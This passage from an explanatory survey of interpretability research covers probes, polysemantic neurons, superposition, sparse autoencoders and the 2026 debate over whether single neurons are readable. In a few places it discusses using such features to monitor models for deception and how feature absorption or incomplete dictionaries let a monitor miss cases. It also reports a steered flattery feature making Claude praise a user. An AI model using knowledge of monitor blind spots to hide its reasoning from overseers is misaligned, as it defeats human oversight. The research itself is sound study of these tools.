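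Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to form hypotheses about what a model might be computing, then testing those hypotheses with interventions. One such intervention is to patch only the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction. For uses that only require a warning when certain information is present, such as some safety monitoring, it may not be necessary to know whether the model uses that information.

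An intervention can also show that a probe's label is misleading. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features while a model judged 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model did not become more accurate, so the features seem to have pushed it towards saying "True" whether or not the statement was true.

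## Neurons with several meanings, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that a researcher thought to look for. To learn what a network represents without choosing properties in advance, researchers can find out what each of its parts responds to. Neurons were the obvious parts to try, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This is the main technical reason for believing that a network's parts have no meaning of their own.

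### Polysemantic neurons

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Many seemed to have one meaning, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. But one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images that activated it strongly, they saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and nothing that cats and cars have in common. They called neurons like this polysemantic. (Some researchers challenged this reading in 2026.)

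Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues also saw a network mix two meanings that it had already separated. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron responded to cars by detecting windows above wheels. The next layer spread this information over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The mixing evidently wasn't due to an inability to distinguish cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that mixing them saves neurons, because later layers can still distinguish them as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

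In language models, neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rarer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained at Anthropic. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A member of the team scored neurons on a scale up to 14, giving high scores when he had a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the text that activated the neuron and the tokens it made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. He included weak activations because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when only their strongest examples are considered.

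OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) described a much larger survey. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Each explanation was scored by how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so some neurons may have scored low because GPT-4 explained them badly. But the high scores were not very reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident and found high error rates. In interventions, the neurons had little or no causal effect related to the concepts in their explanations.

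### More features than neurons

The superposition hypothesis is a proposed explanation for these results. According to the hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons because each feature corresponds to a direction that involves many neurons, and these directions overlap. If so, the parts with a clear meaning are directions rather than individual neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training could produce such an arrangement. They used invented data so that they would know the true features. Each input $x$ is a list of features, and each feature is either absent (0) or present with a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover it:

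$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed space. The entries of $W^{\top}W$ measure how much each pair of directions overlaps, and an entry is zero if the two are at right angles. Training reduces the error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The researchers control two things: the importance $I_i$ of each feature, and the sparsity $S$, which is the probability that a feature is absent.

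The simplest example has two features and room to store one number. The network can store one feature and discard the other, or store both in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. A positive $h$ then represents feature 1 and a negative $h$ represents feature 2. If feature 1 is 0.8 and feature 2 is absent, $h$ is 0.8 and the network recovers both values exactly, because ReLU turns the −0.8 it would otherwise output for feature 2 into zero. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, $h$ is 0.3 and the network outputs 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

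So sharing causes no error unless both features are present. If each is present independently with probability $p$, both are present with probability $p^2$, and the average squared error is $p^2/3$. Dropping a feature and always guessing its average value gives an average squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error from dropping one | Error from sharing |
|---|---|---|
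| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Dropping one feature is four times better than sharing when both are always present, but sharing is about 100 times better when each is present 1% of the time. These figures assume that the features are independent and equally important. Elhage and colleagues show that the ReLU is essential, because a network without it never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

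With two dimensions there is room for more elaborate arrangements. When five equally important features were each present 5% of the time, the trained network arranged their directions as a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Each feature then overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the two features further away. Ignoring the bias, the network would report these values:

| | Only feature 1 present, at strength 1 | Features 1 and 3 present, at strength 1 |
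|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Feature 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 5 | 0.31 | 0 |

If only feature 1 is present, the answer is nearly right, and a small negative bias can reduce the false readings of 0.31. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. But when each feature is present in 5% of inputs, two or more of the five appear together in only 2.3% of inputs. If each were present in 50% of inputs, that figure would be 81%, and the pentagon would work badly. When features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest.

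Importance also matters, because a rare feature that hardly affects the error may not be worth storing. When Elhage and colleagues varied importance and sparsity, features tended to switch abruptly between being absent, sharing dimensions with other features, and having a dimension to themselves.

Large networks have room for far more features than these examples suggest. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. Networks can also compute with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues trained a small one to calculate absolute values this way. A later mathematical construction checks whether both features are present for every pair among $m$ features, using a number of neurons that grows only about as fast as $m^{2/3}$.

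The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. Whether it does so in language models depends on whether their features are also rare and correspond to directions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results would generalise.

### Other reasons why a neuron may look meaningless

People often say that neural networks have distributed representations, meaning that information is spread over many neurons. Pierre Baldi's remark about the digits of a phone number is one version of this claim. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the phrase covers two different ideas, composition and superposition.

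Suppose a network has to represent objects in four colours and four shapes, using neurons that are either on or off. It could use 16 neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape. It could also use eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a red square turns on the "red" and "square" neurons. In this second scheme, called composition, the representation of a red square is distributed over two neurons, but each has a plain meaning, so a person who understands the eight neurons can interpret all 16 combinations.

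The network could manage with only four neurons by numbering the objects from 0 to 15 and writing each number in binary. This is superposition in its most extreme form, and no neuron means "red" or "square". If objects 5 (0101) and 10 (1010) were shown together, they would turn on all four neurons. That is the code for object 15, so the network would indicate something that isn't there, as in the pentagon.

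A representation can also look distributed because its features are rotated relative to its entries, as with French text and questions in the residual stream. Such a representation still has no more features than entries, so finding the right rotation would be enough to separate the features.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token, and a network with one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts perfectly in that case and has to guess among three tokens in the others, so its average penalty is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even though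 no features overlap.

This rules out training networks without superposition and then reading their neurons, as Bricken and colleagues had hoped to do. Even when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. They therefore turned to separating the features in an ordinary model after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a layer's activations $x$ are a sum of a few features from a long list:

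$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant. If researchers knew the directions, they could try to work out which features are present in a given activation. But they have only many activations, and don't know the directions or the strengths.

A sparse autoencoder learns both at once. Its encoder turns an activation into feature strengths, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

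$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over the activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features in use, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

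Without the penalty there would be no reason for the features to mean anything, because a dictionary with more directions than neurons can rebuild the same activation in endlessly many ways. Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (3, 4). One can write it as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or simply as 5 times the last one. Both are exact, but the penalties are $7\lambda$ and $5\lambda$, so training favours the version with one feature. (All directions must have length 1, or the autoencoder could lower the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths.)

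The method assumes that each real feature is rarely active, which is also necessary for superposition to work well. Mathematicians have more powerful algorithms for the same problem, but Bricken and colleagues avoided them, partly because those algorithms might recover information that the model itself can't access. Large probes raise much the same worry. An autoencoder with one hidden layer, by contrast, is about as powerful as the model's own MLP layer.

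### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already tried sparse autoencoders on a small transformer, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues were working on them at the same time as Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. The Anthropic team trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the one-layer model. They mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million samples of text and another 292 almost never did, so the researchers set them aside.

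The features had a median score of 12, compared with 0 for the neurons on the same scale. The scorer didn't know which were features and which were neurons, but he was one of the researchers, and the sample covered only 162 features and neurons in total. Features also did better in an automated test. Claude was given a description of when a feature or neuron activates and had to pick out tokens that the feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

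One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the data were in that script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% when the activation was strong. At the weakest activations the figure was 25%, so the feature was less specific to Arabic script than its strongest activations suggest. No single neuron matched the feature. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons contributed substantially to the feature's direction. Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that 92% of the features were spread over more than ten neurons.

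Bricken and colleagues then tested how changing the feature affected the model's output. When they removed it while the model processed Arabic text, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they fixed it at its highest observed value after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the model wrote Arabic script instead of continuing to count. These are good tests because the autoencoder learns only from activations, without information about their effect on the output, so the method doesn't guarantee that a feature that responds to Arabic will also make Arabic more likely.

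Nobody knew whether this would work on a large model. The amount of computation was itself a serious obstacle, since a dictionary with 100 features for each of 10,000 neurons needs about 20 billion weights. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model.

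One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature responded to flattery, and raising its value made Claude effusively praise a user who claimed to have invented the saying "stop and smell the roses".

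Steering of this kind is strong evidence that a direction affects what the model writes and that the effect fits the feature's label. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because a feature set to ten times its normal maximum may have effects that it never has otherwise. Steering also doesn't show whether the feature activates on unrelated text. To test whether the model relied on a feature for a particular answer, it is better to remove the feature and see how the output changes, as Bricken and colleagues did with an Arabic feature. Even then, other parts of the model may compensate and hide the effect.

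### What the features leave out

A simple test of a dictionary is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts. In the one-layer model, this worsened predictions 21% as much as deleting the MLP layer did, so Bricken and colleagues say the features recover 79% of what the layer contributes. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

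The last few percent may be the hardest to recover. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features that each improve the predictions very slightly. Even a small loss matters in a large model. OpenAI reported in 2024 that when it passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A larger dictionary doesn't automatically fill the gap. About 65% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary never activated. Researchers can still find and use particular features, but the gap is serious for anyone who hopes to rule out deception.

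Even with a complete dictionary, the weights between features would be hard to interpret. In the pentagon, neighbouring features affect each other by 0.31 only because they share the space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining one answer to explaining how a model works in general.

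### Are they the model's own features?

The features also depend on the dictionary size that researchers choose. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. This is called feature splitting, and it can be informative, since the researchers had not expected the model to distinguish encoded text from other data. But one of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, and it isn't obvious how far the splitting should go.

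Bricken and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries give a coarse summary of the same features that larger ones show in detail. This is a reasonable defence, since a map of countries and a map of counties can both be accurate. But it means that there may be no single correct count of a model's features.

Absorption is harder to defend because it makes a feature's label wrong. Suppose a model has one direction for "begins with S" and another, at right angles, for the word "short", and both have strength 1 whenever "short" appears. Using two features adds $2\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty. A single feature for "short" that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, which adds only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors leaving the "begins with S" feature off for "short". David Chanin and colleagues reported this problem in 2024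 with features for the first letters of words. Anyone monitoring a model with such a feature would miss cases for no apparent reason.

Training the autoencoder again can also produce different features. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature with the most similar one in the other model, and the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The result was worse in a larger model, even when only the autoencoders' random starting weights changed. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that just 30% of the features were shared.

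Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with absorption, duplicate features and features that never activate. Two dictionaries may divide the same information differently, so the instability doesn't prove that the features are fictitious. But researchers who find no feature for a behaviour in one dictionary should be slow to conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

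In 2025, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights, and the standard automated scores often rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. One explanation is that text already consists of rare, overlapping features, and random weights largely preserve them. A feature that activates on the word "file" is easy to explain, but it doesn't show what the model learned in training.

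Bricken and colleagues had tried something similar by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer. The features they found mostly responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "nature", and the researchers couldn't make sense of the others. This is compatible with the later result, because the automated scores measure whether someone can predict when a feature activates. A feature for "file" can score as high as one for something the model had to work out. The 2025 researchers agreed that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but their experiment undermines the use of average scores to show that a dictionary has captured that computation.

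A feature's effect on the output is better evidence, because a network with random weights would not be expected to predict Arabic after Arabic text. Researchers can also run every test on a randomised copy of the model and count only the difference between the two results, much as Hewitt and Liang compared probes trained on real tags with probes trained on random ones.

### Later designs and curved features

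Several later designs fix particular defects. The sparsity penalty makes features look weaker than they are. If the right strength is 5, training minimises $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. A TopK autoencoder drops this penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, setting the rest to zero. Matryoshka autoencoders train a small group of features to rebuild the activations, then a larger group that includes the small one, and so on. This encourages general features such as "begins with S" to stay active on "short", because the small group must rebuild the activations without a special feature for that word. Transcoders imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations.

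All of these designs still assume that a feature is a straight direction along which only the strength varies, but some information doesn't fit this description. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, so that Sunday lies between Saturday and Monday. A sparse autoencoder could cover the circle with seven features, one for each day, but the order of the days would only be visible in how the features' directions were arranged. For something continuous, such as the angle of an object, each feature would cover a short arc, and a larger dictionary would only produce shorter arcs. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that such curved structures might explain why features keep splitting.

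In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire was working on methods that look for small groups of dimensions in which an idea can occupy a curved surface. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, described them in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. In an image model, "rabbit" took up a few dimensions rather than one, with the ears in one region and the face in another. For a video of a walking wolf, the activations in one such group moved in step with the animal, which suggests that the model tracks the wolf's body and its position in space. Without an intervention, though, this shows only that the information is present, as with a successful probe. Balsam doesn't expect these methods to replace all others, and thinks researchers will need different tools for the residual stream, the MLP layers and attention.

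## The dispute over whether single neurons can be understood directly

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because most neurons seemed to have no clear meaning. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly wrong. He had helped create that impression himself. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described the cat-and-car neuron, and started OpenAI's project to explain GPT-2's neurons. He now thinks researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to separate their meanings. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

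### Two famous examples from image models

The best-known evidence for superposition in image models was a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread information about cars across several dog neurons. Cammarata found it with Chris Olah in 2019. He writes that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. He also thinks they misread it. If the network were storing "car" across the dog neurons, some later part should recover it from that combination, and he says none does.

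Two articles in the Chinese technology press, DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) and 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explain how Cammarata reinterpreted the old examples. In his new reading, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is facing the camera with its two sides symmetrical, as a car or a dog can be. InceptionV1's training photographs contained many more dogs than cars, so the images researchers generated to activate these neurons turned into dogs.

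Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Cat faces and the fronts of cars have this shape. So do fox faces, leaping flames and the jets of water from a fireboat, which also activate the neuron. Round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation.

The new description covers pictures that "cats and cars" does not, which counts in its favour. But people who look for a common feature in a mixed set of pictures can often find one. A stricter test would measure whether plain V shapes activate the neuron more than photographs of cats and cars in which no V is visible.

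InceptionV1's last layer was also part of the case for superposition, because almost none of its neurons seemed readable. Cammarata blames an architecture that overloaded the later layers, and the weak tools of the time. He trained ConvNeXt, a newer design, at a similar size and on the same photographs. Like a transformer, it has residual connections, which let each layer add to the output of earlier layers. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, the deep layers were still messy, though he says the least readable neurons had only come to respond to related subjects as well. The comparison is good evidence that a network doesn't have to be messy, but the original InceptionV1's last layer is still hard to read.

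Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. According to 雷峰网, one of the ten neurons responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and the ten neurons did not combine unrelated features.

This is weaker evidence against the superposition hypothesis than it seems, because the toy models predict that features share neurons only when the features are rare, and curves occur in most photographs. Cammarata's smallest ConvNeXt networks are a better test because they involve rare features, such as particular kinds of car. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. He would expect this result and the superposition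 hypothesis does not predict it, but the result depends on his own judgement of what each neuron does.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's alternative explanation for neurons with several meanings is recursive generalization. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and during training comes to detect related things, which can lead to others in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

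A researcher who knows one of a neuron's meanings can look for the rest among related concepts if the meanings develop from one another, but knows almost nothing about the rest if the network combines features arbitrarily.

A short chain of associations can connect almost anything, so a chain that someone proposes after seeing a neuron's responses is weak evidence. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and to dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. Cammarata has better evidence, because he can watch neurons during training and see the order in which the meanings appear. He could also ask for chains between the responses of two neurons picked at random, much as Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random tags. If people found plausible chains just as often for these pairs, the chains proposed for a single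 neuron would be weak evidence about it.

### Counting the jobs of a neuron

The essay's most quoted figure is about Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, and it counts "poles" instead of neurons. A ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative, but many current models use gated neurons, whose activation can have either sign:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

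Here $x$ is the neuron's input, $g$ and $u$ are two sets of weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If $g \cdot x$ is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when $u \cdot x$ is 3 and about −5.3 when $u \cdot x$ is −3. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the two signs, called poles, have opposite effects.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In OpenAI's 2023 project, about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

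DeepTech深科技 points out that these figures are not directly comparable because the models, tools and criteria all differ. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the newer figure, since a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, would count as two poles with one function each.

The treatment of weak activations makes an even bigger difference. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. It also seemed to respond to some unrelated text, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". His tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Bricken and colleagues, whose median neuron scored 0, deliberately included weak activations, while Cammarata thinks strong activations deserve more trust. He says that the share depends on such choices and that no single score is very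 important, but reviewers had felt lost without a rough number.

### Testing the descriptions

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

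They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. They kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the right token a probability about 6% lower.

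For ordinary text, a small share of activations accounts for most of the model's performance at each token. Different neurons are strong on different tokens, so this doesn't make 92% of them useless. An average can also hide a large loss on something rare, and the measurement doesn't test whether anyone can understand the remaining neurons.

Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drove each one and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

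AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested these descriptions in several ways. In one test, a second model given only the description distinguished passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. Random passages rarely mention Colorado, so the description "Colorado" could score well even if the neuron responded only to Denver.

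DeepTech深科技 reports a harder test from Cammarata's essay, on 200 randomly chosen neurons. An agent used each description to write passages that should activate the neuron and similar passages that should not. Among the descriptions the team could properly evaluate, 76% of the passages that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of those that should not. The descriptions clearly contain real information, but about a quarter of the passages meant to activate a neuron strongly did not.

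Tigges and colleagues also had a model use the description to predict a neuron's activation at every token. They removed the neuron, put the predicted activations in its place, and found that this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

This test is the most informative because the description has to capture when and how strongly the neuron fires, in a way that matters to the model. But it covers only strong activations. It also compares the model with and without a neuron's real activations, and doesn't show how well the model would work if predictions replaced all its neurons at once and errors in one layer affected the next.

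Agents could use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard with a wrong description, but quite possible with one that omitted a second kind of text the neuron responds to.

### Do larger models get simpler?

The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it, instead of fixing the share of neurons to keep.

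In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

| Family | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
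|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This supports part of what Tigges and colleagues found, that larger models rely on a smaller share of their neurons. Still, a person who read one description a second would need 79 hours to get through the neurons behind a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. Cammarata proposes giving the reading to AI agents, which his team has already used to examine up to 100,000 diagrams of how neurons affect one another.

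The 23-model study also qualifies the original figure of 7.8%. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When the shared expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

The router may also make the neurons in an expert look more selective than they are, because they receive only the tokens it sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering program sorted the same tokens. Inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

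None of this tests whether the neurons are readable, so the study's title claims more than the results support. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure separately.

### Small circuits made of neurons

A single behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons than accurate prediction in general does. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported evidence of this in November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are".

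They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice of verb, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average activation. Let $D$ be the score for the right verb form minus the score for the wrong one. The measure of success was

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{D_{\text{kept}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}$$

where $D_{\text{none}}$ is the result with every neuron fixed at its average. About 200 neurons were enough to bring this close to 1, counting a neuron again for each token at which it mattered. In the reverse test, fixing just those neurons did nearly as much harm as fixing all of them.

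Earlier studies had needed much larger sets. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what those studies measured, which was the list of numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The entries in that list have no fixed meaning. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating contributions then made neurons about as efficient as features from sparse autoencoders.

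Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing any of the other groups except "state" also altered the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, turning down one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

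These are interventions, so they are better evidence than descriptions alone. But the researchers chose how strongly to change each group, and the tidy explanation covers only 23 of the 257 neurons. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Compression in the residual stream

One can accept much of Cammarata's case about neurons and still believe in superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks a typical model working close to its full capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

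She argues that features overlapping everywhere would interfere with each other too much, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth the resources it would take. The residual stream also needs compression much more, since neurons in every layer share it and far outnumber its entries. She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's parameters into components, which finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons were storing many extra features, one would expect it to find more.

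On this view, neurons could be readable while the directions in the residual stream still overlapped. Evidence about neurons therefore can't show whether sparse autoencoders are needed to interpret the stream, where Templeton and colleagues found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Linsefors herself doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

### What counts as one thing?

People can disagree about how many functions a neuron has, depending on whether they look at what activates it or at what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), produced for Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated functions if judged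 by what activates it, but only one if judged by its output, which makes "John" more likely both times. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata, but the test counted only concepts contributed at the same time, so a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts on different occasions could still pass.

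The better way of counting depends on the purpose. The neuron can be treated as having one job when explaining why the model wrote "John", but not when warning about password cracking, because the Gospel would also activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. A figure such as 90% therefore means little without a definition of "job" and a stated purpose for the description.

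### Readable neurons and an understood model

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected in October, before Tigges and colleagues had published their results. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

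The November study weakens Potts's first complaint because it adds measurements to what had been a hunch. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone could accurately describe nearly every neuron and still not know how they work together to produce an answer. In the staircase lamp example, knowing that C counts the switches and D detects when both are up is almost the whole explanation, since only a few weights connect them. A language model has far more connections. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

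Interference weights are one reason to expect the connections to be hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that such a weight can be large even between two parts that never work together, so someone reading the weights might mistake it for a real step in the computation. Anthropic's researchers had already seen that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

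Some researchers would rather change how models are trained. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary training as producing "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". The company's researchers, including Leo Gao, trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to follow. Their work predates Cammarata's essay, but it implies that dense connections would make a model hard to understand even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

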